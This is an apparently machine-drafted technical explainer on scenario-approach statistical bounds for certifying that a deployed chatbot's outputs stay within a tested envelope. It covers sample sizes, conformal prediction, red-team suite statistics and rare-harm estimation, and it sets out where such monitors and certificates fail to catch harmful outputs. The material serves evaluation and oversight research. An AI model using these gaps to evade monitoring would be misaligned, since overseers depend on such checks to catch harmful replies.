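# Scenario-approach containment bounds for deployed AI models: what they certify and how many samples they need

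## What a containment bound claims

A containment bound is a statistical upper limit on the probability that a system's next observation will fall outside a region fitted to many earlier observations. The scenario approach, which control engineers developed in the 2000s, supplies such bounds without assuming that the observations follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. It is a newer question whether the approach can support a useful claim about an AI model already in use.

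Suppose a company tests its customer-support chatbot on 4,000 conversations and finds nothing alarming. It wants to tell a large client that the bot's live outputs will stay within what the tests showed. As stated, that claim is too vague to be true or false.

To sharpen it, the company has to measure something. A feature is a number that it computes from an output or a whole conversation: a harm score from a classifier, the length of the longest reply, one coordinate of an embedding (a list of numbers by which a neural network encodes the meaning of a text). With three features, each conversation becomes a point in three-dimensional space. The envelope is the region that the company fits around the 4,000 points, for instance the smallest box that holds them all, and each conversation that goes into the fit is a scenario. The violation probability, V, is the probability that a fresh conversation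 falls outside the envelope. Nobody can read V off the data, because it depends on the unknown distribution from which conversations come. The company can, however, choose a risk level ε (epsilon), say 1%, and a confidence parameter β (beta), say one in 100,000, and collect enough scenarios to support one sentence:

*With confidence 1 − β, the probability that a fresh conversation from distribution P falls outside the fitted envelope is at most ε.*

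The notation here is close to that of *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026). S is the sample of N scenarios, Γ(S) is the envelope, and Z is a fresh observation. V = P{Z ∉ Γ(S) | S} is the probability that Z falls outside the envelope, given the sample. The certificate holds when the probability of drawing a sample with V > ε is at most β.

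### Two layers of probability

β concerns the test sample, which the company draws once. ε concerns every conversation that comes afterwards.

*Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021) illustrates the difference with a toy medical example, in which a cheap measurement predicts the result of an invasive one. Campi, Carè and Garatti took 100 patients with both measurements and fitted the narrowest band of constant width around a straight line that contained all 100. They had invented the patient population, so they could compute V exactly. They repeated the exercise 1,000 times with new patients, and V varied because each sample gave a different band, but it never went above 11%. The exact probability of drawing a sample with V above 11% is 7.73 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 1,300, so ε is 11% and β is 7.73 × 10⁻⁴. A doctor who uses one such band should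 be prepared for as many as 11 in 100 future patients to fall outside it, and accept a one-in-1,300 chance that the true share is higher.

*The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) gives an extreme example of an unlucky sample, in which all N draws return the same scenario. For the chatbot, that would be 4,000 conversations that all happened to be the same question about a refund. Less extreme bad luck is harder to spot, and the company generally cannot tell from its data whether its sample was unlucky. Once the company has fitted the envelope, V is a fixed number that either exceeds 1% or does not, so β describes how often the whole procedure of sampling and fitting goes wrong.

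The required sample grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so β can be made very small with relatively few extra scenarios. The 2009 tutorial treats 10⁻¹⁰ as "in practice zero" and still requires only a few thousand scenarios. Reducing ε increases the required sample far more, and ε is the figure that users notice. If the chatbot handles a million conversations a month, a true certificate at ε = 1% still allows 10,000 of them to fall outside the envelope. A company that advertises "99.999% confidence" is quoting β, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of conversations that stay inside.

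β also accumulates. Suppose the company fits two envelopes, each with β of one in 1,000, looks at both and keeps the one it prefers. Campi and colleagues point out that the probability of a false certificate can then reach two in 1,000, however perversely the company chooses. With M candidates it is at most M times β, which is one practical reason to start from a very small β.

The same structure appears in "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a machine-learning framework for judging what a learner can infer from a finite sample. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) explain that "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately correct" to the tolerated violation.

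### Any distribution, but the same one twice

Campi, Carè and Garatti reran their medical example on a quite different population, one that a straight line fits closely. The band was much thinner, but the distribution of V was exactly the same, as it would be in this example for any population with a probability density. The scenario approach is "distribution-free" in this sense. It assumes that P "exists but is not known to the decision-maker", and the bound holds whatever P is.

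The certificate holds only if the scenarios and the fresh conversation are drawn from the same distribution P. The company doesn't need to know P's shape, but if it tests on one distribution and deploys on another, it needs a further argument about what happens when traffic changes.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses an arithmetical example to show how much the choice of distribution matters. An image classifier recognises cats 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs should measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs should measure 86%. At the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, roughly three to four, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers' arithmetic is correct, and each could attach a small β to the result, but both tested the classifier on a different mix of animals from the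 one German customers would encounter. The same problem arises when a chatbot's testers mostly ask about passwords but its customers mostly dispute bills.

The theorems also restrict how the scenarios relate to one another, usually by requiring them to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every conversation is drawn from the same source and no draw influences another. A tester who writes fifty variations on one complaint violates independence. If a company collects half its conversations before a product launch and half after it, they are probably not identically distributed.

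Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Every i.i.d. sample is exchangeable, but an exchangeable sample need not be independent. For example, if the company picks conversations at random from an archive of 10,000 without repeats, every order is equally likely, but the picks are not independent because each one changes what remains. A steady trend over time violates both conditions.

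Calafiore assumes i.i.d. data, and the central step of his proof shows why the order of the data must carry no information. He pools the test conversations with some later ones. If order carries no information, any N conversations from the pool were equally likely to have been the tests. Only a few conversations determine the envelope fitted to the whole pool, and the later conversations all stay inside the company's envelope exactly when those few were among the tests. The bound comes from counting how often a random split puts them there. If the later conversations differ systematically from the earlier ones, the split is not random and the count no longer gives a valid bound.

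Conformal prediction, a related method that sets a threshold from ranked calibration scores, needs only exchangeability in its standard form, according to Samari and colleagues. The tradeoff is that the standard guarantee is averaged over possible calibration samples, which combines the two layers of probability into one. Some variants keep the two layers separate.

The scenario theorists Campi, Carè and Garatti call the i.i.d. assumption "limiting" and suggest ways to approximate it, such as cutting one long dependent record into separate episodes. For a chatbot, the natural episode is the whole conversation, since each reply depends on those before it. Samari and colleagues add that independent data require a separate run of the system for every sample, which is slow and disruptive on real equipment, and they conclude that the approach mainly suits simulators. Starting a new chatbot conversation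 is easier than rerunning a power plant, but the users are harder to deal with because the company cannot rerun their behavior at will.

### Origins in control engineering

The theory began with the problem of designing a controller that works for every possible value of an uncertain quantity, such as a friction coefficient, when there are infinitely many values. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi (2005) proposed drawing N values at random, designing a controller that works for those, and bounding the share of unseen values for which it fails. In *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006), they applied the idea to control problems that are hard to solve for the worst case.

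Their first bounds were loose. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) replaced them with a bound that cannot be improved without narrowing the class of problems. One of its examples, the smallest disk around 1,650 random points in the plane, is an envelope in the chatbot company's sense. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, the disk contains at least 99% of the probability. For the same disk, the earlier bound guarantees only a confidence of at least −47.4, which is uninformative. For a design with ten adjustable numbers, at ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵, the newer bound cut the required sample from 8,675 scenarios to 2,942.

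The 2009 tutorial by Campi and colleagues gives a typical use in control. They design a compensator, a device that counteracts noise, for a system with four uncertain parameters. They draw 5,206 sets of parameter values and choose the compensator that minimizes the worst output variance over those sets. That worst variance is 1.16. With ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the variance is then at most 1.16 for all but 1% of the possible systems.

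The 1% is a share of the square that was sampled uniformly to generate the parameter values, and it may differ from the share of real installations that would exceed the limit. The tutorial notes that P sometimes measures how likely situations are, and sometimes only the relative importance the designer assigns to them. A red team, meaning staff who deliberately try to provoke bad outputs, also chooses the distribution it samples from. A certificate based on its conversations may be sound, but ε would then be a share of red-team conversations.

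### The operational design domain

The closest engineering analogue to the chatbot company's claim is an automated vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed the vehicle to work, such as types of road, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that a vehicle that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads, and proposes that developers define such domains for AI systems in general.

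Engineers validate these domains partly by sampling, and they have also had to ask how many scenarios are enough to validate a claimed domain. In *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) report that they found no rigorous answer in the earlier scenario-sampling literature. In their paper, a scenario is a simulated or real traffic situation that unfolds over time. They treat the vehicle as a black box and derive finite-sample guarantees that runs starting inside a given set of traffic states remain inside it.

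The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Besides carrying out credible testing and presenting structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, manufacturers must monitor and report its performance in service, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

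Some writers on language-model agents have already borrowed the concept. *Position* (2026) proposes layered guarantees for such agents, in which leaving the certified domain invalidates every guarantee that depends on it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists 52 candidate use cases in finance and says an agent should halt, refuse or escalate when a request lies outside its assessed domain. For example, a market-research agent should refuse to take part in margin calls.

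The analogy is imperfect in two ways. A design domain restricts the conditions that a system meets, whereas an envelope describes what the system produces. A domain also usually sets boundaries without specifying how often each condition within them occurs. Two test programmes can both stay within "customer support, in English, for retail clients" and still arrive at different values of V, for the same reason that the two testers of the cat-and-dog classifier disagreed. Wiesbrock therefore proposes assigning a probability to each part of the domain and sampling test cases accordingly. A containment certificate must also name a distribution, because V has no definite value without one.

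A client who receives the chatbot company's certificate needs to know what the company measured, which distribution it drew the test conversations from, and how many of those conversations were independent draws. The statement "We tested 4,000 conversations" includes none of this information. If the 4,000 are light rewrites of 200 templates, for instance, the correct value of N may be closer to 200.

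### Contained is not the same as safe

Even with good answers to all three, the certificate establishes only that live outputs will mostly resemble the tested ones in the features the company measured. Suppose the chatbot gave the wrong refund deadline in 3% of the test conversations and nobody noticed. Those replies were polite, of ordinary length, and low on the harm score, so they lie inside the envelope. The certificate is still true, but the bot will keep misquoting the deadline in roughly 3% of live conversations, and those replies will not count as violations. A helpful reply can also fall outside the envelope if, for example, a customer pastes in a long contract and the bot writes an unusually long response.

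Weng and colleagues make the same point about vehicles. Staying inside a set is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a vehicle can also stay inside an unsafe set. Their example is the set of states from which a collision is inevitable, which a car cannot leave before it crashes.

A useless envelope can also easily have a low violation probability. A region that covers every possible output, for example, has a V of zero. In the medical example, the first band was wide, with large empty areas, yet it carried the same guarantee as the much thinner band for the second population. Campi and colleagues therefore judge a band's width separately from its reliability, and the chatbot company would have to do the same. For containment to count as evidence of safety, someone must also check what lies inside the envelope and whether a harmful reply would show up in the chosen features.

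## One score and one threshold

The simplest envelope has one feature and one edge. The company runs N outputs (for the chatbot, whole conversations) through a harm classifier and sets the limit at the highest score. V is then the probability that a fresh output scores above that limit. The company must choose the classifier before drawing the sample, because a classifier tuned on the test outputs would score them differently from new ones.

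No test output exceeds the limit because the limit was constructed that way, so this fact alone proves nothing. The proof needs a reference point that doesn't depend on the sample. We assume for now that scores vary continuously, so ties never occur. Then there is a score q that a fresh output exceeds with probability exactly ε. The company doesn't know q, but q depends only on the distribution P.

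V is greater than ε when the limit lies below q. The limit is the highest of the N scores, so it lies below q only when all N of them do. Each score has a probability of 1 − ε of lying below q, and the draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

P(V > ε) = (1 − ε)ᴺ

The certificate requires this to be at most β. Taking logarithms and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(1/β) / −ln(1 − ε), which is roughly ln(1/β) / ε when ε is small.

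The equation for P(V > ε) holds at every ε, so it also gives the full distribution of V, which is Beta(1, N) with an average of 1/(N + 1). With 2,995 test outputs, V averages 0.033%, half of all samples give a V below 0.023%, and one in twenty gives a V above 0.1%. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) derives the same average and also shows that the probability of V staying below 5/N is 99.9% when N = 10 and falls only to 99.3% as N grows.

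### The price of ε and the price of β

| Risk level ε | N at β = 5% | N at β = one in a million | Violations allowed per million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 13,815,504 | 1 |

Moving from the 5% column to the next makes an unlucky sample 50,000 times rarer but takes only 4.6 times as many tests. Each extra test multiplies β, the probability of an unlucky sample, by 1 − ε, so β shrinks exponentially. At ε = 0.1%, about 2,300 more tests divide β by ten, whatever its starting value.

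Reducing ε does not benefit from this compounding. A kind of output that occurs once in a million draws will usually be absent from a sample of a few thousand, and no analysis of that sample can then reveal it. N therefore has to grow in proportion to 1/ε.

The chatbot company wanted ε = 1% and β of one in 100,000. With one score and one limit, 1,146 conversations are enough. Its 4,000 conversations, if they are independent, certify ε = 0.29% at the same β. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) describes using the formula both to choose a sample size in advance and to find the guarantee that an existing sample supports.

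Control engineers needed such a bound to estimate a system's worst-case performance by random sampling. *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene) derived explicit sample sizes and stressed how much smaller they were than classical ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for estimating rates, requires about 1.8 million samples to measure a rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. The limit requires 2,995 because the company only has to rule out values of V above 0.1%, rather than measure V.

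The same formula applies when a tester fixes the pass mark beforehand and sees no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses it to examine public sets of harmful prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of passing all 313 StrongREJECT prompts and a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 AdvBench prompts. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest suite in the review has 2,100. Passing all 2,100 would still bound the harm rate at 0.14% with 95% confidence.

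Real harm scores often tie. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) graded answers with the StrongREJECT judge, a model that returns only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Ties leave the certificate valid but make it conservative, as Hulsman (2022) explains for thresholds of this kind in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*. A coarse scale can also make the certificate worthless. If a single test output scores 1, the limit is 1, and V is zero because no output can exceed it. If the highest test score is 0.5, a violation means a score of 0.75 or more, which is how Angell and colleagues define a harmful output, so the fitted limit coincides with a test at their threshold that found no harmful outputs.

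### Discarding the highest scores

One freak output can push the limit far above everything else in the test. To avoid this, the company can discard the r highest scores and use the next one as the limit. V now exceeds ε when at most r of the N scores lie above q. The number above q follows a binomial distribution, which gives

P(V > ε) = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scores out of N. The distribution of V becomes Beta(r + 1, N − r), with an average of (r + 1)/(N + 1). Setting r to zero recovers the earlier result.

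O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that this is a scenario problem with one adjustable number, the limit, which must be as small as possible without falling below any score still in the sample. Calafiore puts the complexity at r + 1, because the limit depends on the r discarded scores as well as on the one that sets it.

At ε = 0.1% and β = 5%, discarding one score raises the required sample from 2,995 to 4,742, and discarding ten raises it to about 17,000. In return, the company gets a more predictable limit. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) describes the same trade-off, in which a larger sample gives a lower variance. The average V is about a third of the certified 0.1% with nothing discarded and about two thirds with ten scores discarded from 17,000, so discarding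 scores lets the company set a less conservative limit for the same claim.

O'Sullivan and colleagues also quote a formula that doesn't have to be solved numerically: N ≥ (2/ε)(r + ln(1/β)). It gives a sufficient number of outputs, but more than necessary. It requires about 26,000 outputs for ten discards and 5,992 for none, and the latter is twice the exact figure.

The company must choose r before it sees the scores. O'Sullivan and colleagues criticize an earlier study for settling the number of discards only after observing the samples, which the bound does not permit. A company makes the same mistake if it sees three unfavorable scores and then sets r = 3. To keep the option of choosing any r from 0 to 10, it can certify all eleven limits in advance at β/11 each. This loosens the bounds only slightly because they depend weakly on β.

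Discarding an extreme scenario usually improves performance in control design, but in harm testing it means setting aside the worst outputs the company has found. Even if the resulting certificate is correct, r outputs have already exceeded the limit it certifies, and somebody should read them before the company relies on it.

### Wilks's tolerance limits and split conformal prediction

The statistician Samuel Wilks published this arithmetic in 1941 as tolerance limits, which are bounds that contain at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. According to Hulsman, Wilks's central result was that if two ranked observations from a continuous population bound an interval, the distribution of the share inside depends only on the two ranks. Murphy's *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (1948) gives graphs of the solution for samples of up to 500, with up to 100 blocks (the gaps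 between neighboring observations) left outside the limits.

Only the total number of excluded blocks matters, so the company can divide them between the two ends. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) states the problem in this two-sided form. Suppose the company wants to flag replies that are shorter or longer than any in the test. Bounding both ends takes as many outputs as bounding one end and discarding one score. At ε = 1% and β = 5%, the company needs 473 outputs, compared with 299 to bound one end without discarding any scores.

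*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* reports that Herbert Robbins proved, soon after Wilks, that distribution-free tolerance limits can come only from ranked observations. Any distribution-free rule that gets more from the same data would therefore also have to use ranked observations. The paper adds that knowing nothing about the distribution's shape means accepting a wider interval or collecting a larger sample.

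Ranks are also whole numbers, so the achieved confidence often overshoots the target, which *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) names as a major limitation of Wilks's method. With the chatbot company's 4,000 conversations and ε = 0.1%, taking the highest score as the limit gives a β of 1.8%, while discarding one score gives 9.1%. If the company wants a β of 5%, it has to accept 1.8% and a higher limit.

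Split conformal prediction applies the same ranking to a predictor's errors. An analyst fits the predictor on one part of the data, scores its errors on a separate calibration set, and sets the threshold at the score ranked (1 − δ)(N + 1), rounded up, to keep the average violation rate at or below δ. With 999 calibration scores and δ = 0.1%, the threshold is the highest score, and the probability that the next case exceeds it is exactly one in 1,000.

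That guarantee is averaged over calibration sets. For the one set the analyst has, the chance that V exceeds 0.1% is 0.999 to the power 999, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 scores, as before. A vendor who writes "0.1% by conformal prediction" could mean either guarantee, and the one for a single calibration set needs three times as many scores. Hulsman shows that two newer methods, conformal risk control and upper confidence bound calibration, also reduce to these thresholds when the only error that counts is falling outside the set. Conformal risk control gives the averaged guarantee, and upper confidence bound calibration gives the one with a separate β.

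### A whole run under the limit

A client may care less about the rate than about whether any output will exceed the limit. Suppose the company has tested N outputs and the model is about to produce M more. How likely are all M to score at or below the highest test score?

Calafiore's pooling argument applies here, with one output, the highest scorer, determining the envelope. If the N + M outputs are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be that one, because every observation has the same chance of holding any rank, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out. All M new outputs stay under the limit when the highest scorer is one of the N tests, so

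P(all M stay under the limit) = N / (N + M)

The formula contains no ε or β, and the argument doesn't need independence.

After 3,000 tests, the next 3,000 outputs all stay under the limit with probability one half. For a million outputs the probability is about 0.3%. For 99% assurance over a million outputs, the company needs 99 million tests, because there must be 99 times as many tests as outputs covered. Discarding scores lowers the probability further. With 3,000 tests, 3,000 outputs and one discard, the two highest scores in the pool must both belong to tests, so the probability falls from one half to about a quarter. With ten discards it falls to about one in 2,000.

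*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) treats the one-half result as a weakness of tolerance limits. It uses samples of 59, the size needed for the highest value to serve as a limit that covers 95% of a distribution with 95% confidence. In a simulation, the first sample had a maximum of about 45, and 234 of 1,000 further samples had a higher maximum. The one-half figure averages over all possible first samples, so a share of 23% suggests that this first sample happened to set a high limit. The paper's warning is fair for anyone who mistakes the limit for a worst case, but it doesn't contradict the certificate, which allows 5% of individual values to exceed the limit.

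One can also calculate how many violations, or escapes, are likely. In the run of 3,000 cases after 3,000 tests, the probability of no escapes is one half, of exactly one about a quarter, and of exactly two about an eighth. The average is about one. Hulsman gives the general distribution for the number of new cases that a conformal threshold covers, which is beta-binomial.

At a million queries a day, a certified escape rate of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 escapes a day, at the stated confidence. The average over possible samples of 2,995 tests is about 334 a day. Even a rate of one in a million would produce one escape a day on average, as Angell and colleagues point out for harmful outputs. They put the use of language models at billions of queries a day, and at one billion, the 0.1% ceiling is a million escapes a day. The certificate also doesn't limit how far above the threshold an escape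 may score, so it could be at the top of the scale.

### Assuming a shape for the tail

Running three million tests is feasible for a small model. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries, about 3.1 million answers per model, from each of five open models with up to roughly 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when they took only its single most predictable answer, and to 74% of the queries at least once in 10,000 tries. These answers would not support the last row of the table, though, because they come from only 313 queries and are not independent draws from user traffic.

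Researchers who want to reach rarer events with fewer samples must use more than the ranks of the scores. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add an assumption about the tail of the distribution. For each test query, they estimate the probability that it elicits a given bad behavior. They take the ten highest values, transform them so that extreme-value theory predicts a straight line, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

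The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to the transformed values. The forecasts are useful for deciding which risks to examine before release, but they are a poor substitute for a certificate because no β accounts for the possibility that the real tail bends away from the fitted line.

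Angell and colleagues instead sample from a version of the model whose internal activations they have steered to make harmful answers common. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. This technique is called importance sampling. It matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It needs no assumption about the tail's shape, but it estimates the risk for only one query at a time. A finite sample can also easily underestimate that risk if the steered model rarely produces the kind of harm that the original does. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which a client buying a chatbot will seldom have.

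## A box or an ellipsoid around many features

A single harm score leaves out much of what a customer would notice, so the chatbot company may want to track several features. The simplest envelope is a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each feature. For m features, the company fits 2m numbers, choosing the box with the smallest total width that still contains every test conversation. An ellipsoid, which is a stretched and tilted ball, usually fits more tightly because it can tilt to match correlations between features. It requires m numbers for the center and m(m + 1)/2 for the stretch and tilt.

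### The convex scenario theorem

Campi and Garatti proved a bound that covers both shapes. If the company fits d numbers to N independent conversations, then

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

When d = 1, the right-hand side is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the formula for a single limit. For larger d, it is the sum for a single limit set after discarding the d − 1 highest scores. A box with 20 fitted numbers therefore needs as many conversations as a single limit set after discarding the 19 highest scores.

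The theorem requires convexity in the numbers being fitted. If two boxes both contain a given conversation, the box halfway between them contains it too. The same holds for ellipsoids, provided the company describes them in suitable coordinates. The condition doesn't restrict the chatbot or the features, so a feature can be the output of any neural network, however irregular. An envelope made of two separate boxes breaks the condition, because one arrangement may cover a conversation with the first box and another with the second, while the arrangement halfway between them leaves it uncovered.

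The fitting problem must also have exactly one solution. The smallest box is always unique, and if several envelopes tie for smallest, a rule fixed in advance can choose one. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) lists the remaining assumptions: the distribution exists and stays fixed, the draws are i.i.d., and the set of admissible solutions has a nonempty interior.

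The bound depends on d, the number of adjustable numbers in the shape, and not on how many measurements each conversation has. A ball around a fixed center in a 768-dimensional embedding has only its radius to adjust, so d = 1. A box in the same space has two adjustable limits per dimension, so d = 1,536.

### Why so few conversations matter

The proof depends on support scenarios, the conversations whose removal would change the fit. One conversation typically determines the position of each face of a box, and the company could delete all the others without changing the box. A box around two features has four faces, so it has at most four support scenarios, whether the company tests 100 conversations or a million.

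Calafiore and Campi proved that every convex problem has this property, with at most d support scenarios. Geng and Xie trace the result to classical theorems by Helly and Radon, and there is a short argument using Radon's. Suppose that d + 1 conversations were all support scenarios. Dropping any one of them would then allow a smaller envelope that still contains all the others. We can move the current fit a short way towards each of these d + 1 smaller envelopes, stopping at the same, slightly reduced size each time. The results are d + 1 points in a space of d − 1 dimensions, because fixing the size uses up one dimension. By Radon's theorem, such points can always be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet.

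The envelope at the meeting point is a blend of the fits in the first group. Each of those fits can miss only its own dropped conversation, so the blend contains every conversation dropped in the second group. The same envelope is also a blend of the fits in the second group, so it contains every conversation dropped in the first. It therefore contains all the conversations and is smaller than the smallest envelope that does, which is impossible.

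The average V is at most d/(N + 1). Suppose we leave out each of N + 1 conversations in turn and fit the envelope to the other N. The omitted conversation can fall outside the envelope only if it is a support scenario of the full set, and at most d of the N + 1 conversations are support scenarios.

Campi and Garatti needed the whole distribution of V, and they began with problems that have exactly d support scenarios with probability one. Take any m conversations, where m is at least d. One group of d determines the envelope, and each of the C(m, d) possible groups is equally likely to be the one. A particular group determines the envelope when all the other m − d conversations fall inside the envelope fitted to that group alone. If that envelope has violation probability α, this happens with probability (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. Averaging over α and multiplying by the number of groups must give 1:

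C(m, d) × E[(1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ] = 1, for every m ≥ d.

Only one distribution satisfies all these equations. Under it, the probability that an envelope fitted to d conversations has a violation probability of at most α is αᵈ, whatever the conversations are about. Integration then gives the binomial sum as an exact equality, so V follows a Beta(d, N − d + 1) distribution.

Some problems have fewer than d support scenarios. The smallest disk around points in the plane has three fitted numbers, but two distant points can determine it if all the others lie near the middle. For these cases, Campi and Garatti enlarge the solution into a small ball that touches d constraints, shift the constraints slightly at random to remove coincidences, and then let the shifts shrink to zero. The sum is still an upper bound, so the company doesn't have to check whether its problem has fewer than d support scenarios.

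### Sample sizes for boxes and ellipsoids

The table gives the smallest N for which the sum falls to 5% at ε = 1%.

| Envelope | Fitted numbers (d) | Conversations needed (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Box over 2 features | 4 | 773 |
| Box over 10 features | 20 | 2,784 |
| Box over a 768-number embedding | 1,536 | 160,070 |
| Ellipsoid over 10 features | 65 | 7,874 |
| Ellipsoid over a 768-number embedding | 296,064 | about 29.7 million |

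For large d, the required sample is only slightly above d/ε, so each fitted number adds about 100 conversations at ε = 1%. The confidence parameter β then has little effect. Reducing it from 5% to one in a million multiplies the sample by 4.6 for a single threshold but increases it by only 8% for the embedding box. Geng and Xie's version of the simplified formula uses d in place of r and would require 4,599 conversations for the ten-feature box.

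At the same β, the chatbot company's 4,000 conversations certify ε = 0.29% for a single score, about 1.1% for a box over ten features, and about 42% for a box over the full embedding. The ten-feature bound is slightly above the 1% the company hoped for, and no client would accept the full-embedding bound.

Fitting the whole box at once still takes fewer conversations than certifying each feature separately. Geng and Xie describe the usual way to split a joint requirement, which is to give each part a share of ε. With ten features, each pair of limits would have to hold at ε = 0.1% and β = 0.5%, which takes 7,427 conversations instead of the 2,784 needed for the whole box. If the company cares only about high values of ten harm scores, it can use one-sided limits, which reduce d to 10 and N to 1,568.

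Discarding outliers increases the required sample more with many features than with one score, because there are many more ways to choose which ones to drop. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the bound that accounts for this by adding one term to the sum for each discard and multiplying the sum by the number of ways to choose the discards. For the ten-feature box with ten discards, the multiplier is about 20 million, and the required sample rises from 2,784 to about 7,350.

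### Convex hulls in high dimension

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the test points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. It fits more tightly than any box or ellipsoid, which makes it attractive for embeddings, but the theorem gives no sample size for it because a hull has no fixed number of parameters. Its corners are test conversations, and the number of corners can keep growing with the sample.

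The leave-one-out argument still applies. An omitted conversation falls outside the hull of the others exactly when it is a vertex (corner) of the hull of all N + 1. The average V is therefore the average number of vertices divided by N + 1. If nearly every conversation is a vertex, a new one will almost always fall outside the hull.

This happens in surprisingly few dimensions. Suppose that a conversation consists of k independent features, each following a standard normal distribution. Let x and y be two conversations, each written as a list of k numbers. If every other conversation extends less far than x in the direction of x, then x is a vertex. The probability that a particular y extends at least as far as x is at most 2^(−k/2)/2, a bound that halves with every two extra features.

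With 4,000 test conversations and k = 30, at least 93.9% of the points are vertices on average, so at least that share of new conversations falls outside the hull. With k = 50, the share exceeds 99.99%. A box over the same 30 features would have an average V of at most 1.5%. With 768 independent features, the probability that a given conversation is not a vertex is below 10⁻¹¹⁰, so no feasible amount of testing would help. The coordinates of real embeddings are correlated and behave like fewer independent features, but with 4,000 tests, 30 independent features are enough to leave most new conversations outside the hull.

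An ordinary new conversation can fall outside the hull. It comes from the same distribution as the tests, but in 50 dimensions a typical point lies beyond all the others in some direction. A monitor that flagged replies outside the hull would therefore flag almost every reply.

Recovering the shape of the region that outputs can occupy is a stricter goal than a low V. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) study this problem for physical systems in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*. They sample starting states, run the system for a time T, and try to estimate the reachable set, meaning all the states the system could end up in. They require the estimate to be within Hausdorff distance r of the true set, which means that every point of each set lies within r of the other set.

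They prove that no method based on independent samples can avoid exponential growth. In n dimensions, if N is below

(eᴸᵀR/r)ⁿ × ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹,

every estimator fails with a probability above δ on at least one problem in their class. R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and L limits how fast the system can pull neighboring states apart. Suppose the system barely stretches distances, r is a tenth of R and δ is 5%. The formula then gives about 11 million samples in 10 dimensions and 110 trillion in 20.

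The ten-feature box needs only 2,784 conversations because regions that outputs rarely reach add little to V. Liu and colleagues point out that an estimate can miss a thin spike far from everything else and still satisfy a bound on probability. The sample sizes in the table still hold, but a box built from that many conversations may not contain everything the chatbot could say.

Searching deliberately for extreme outcomes helps only somewhat. Liu and colleagues compared uniform sampling with an adversarial method that adjusts the starting states to reach unexplored regions. In their tests, which included a simulated robot arm, the adversarial method used samples more efficiently, but the number needed still rose steeply with dimension. Their lower bound covers only independent samples, so it does not rule out a better adaptive search.

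### Fitting fewer numbers

The simplest remedy is to use only a few features. The company might keep two harm scores, the reply length, and the number of links, and fit a box with d = 8. The certificate then covers only what those four features measure.

As with the number of discards, the company can choose the features after the test if it divides β in advance among all the boxes it might end up with. There are about 1.9 × 10²² ways to pick ten coordinates from a 768-number embedding. Dividing a β of 5% by that number raises the required sample from 2,784 to only about 10,300, because N grows slowly as β shrinks. Knowing which coordinates matter for safety is a harder problem.

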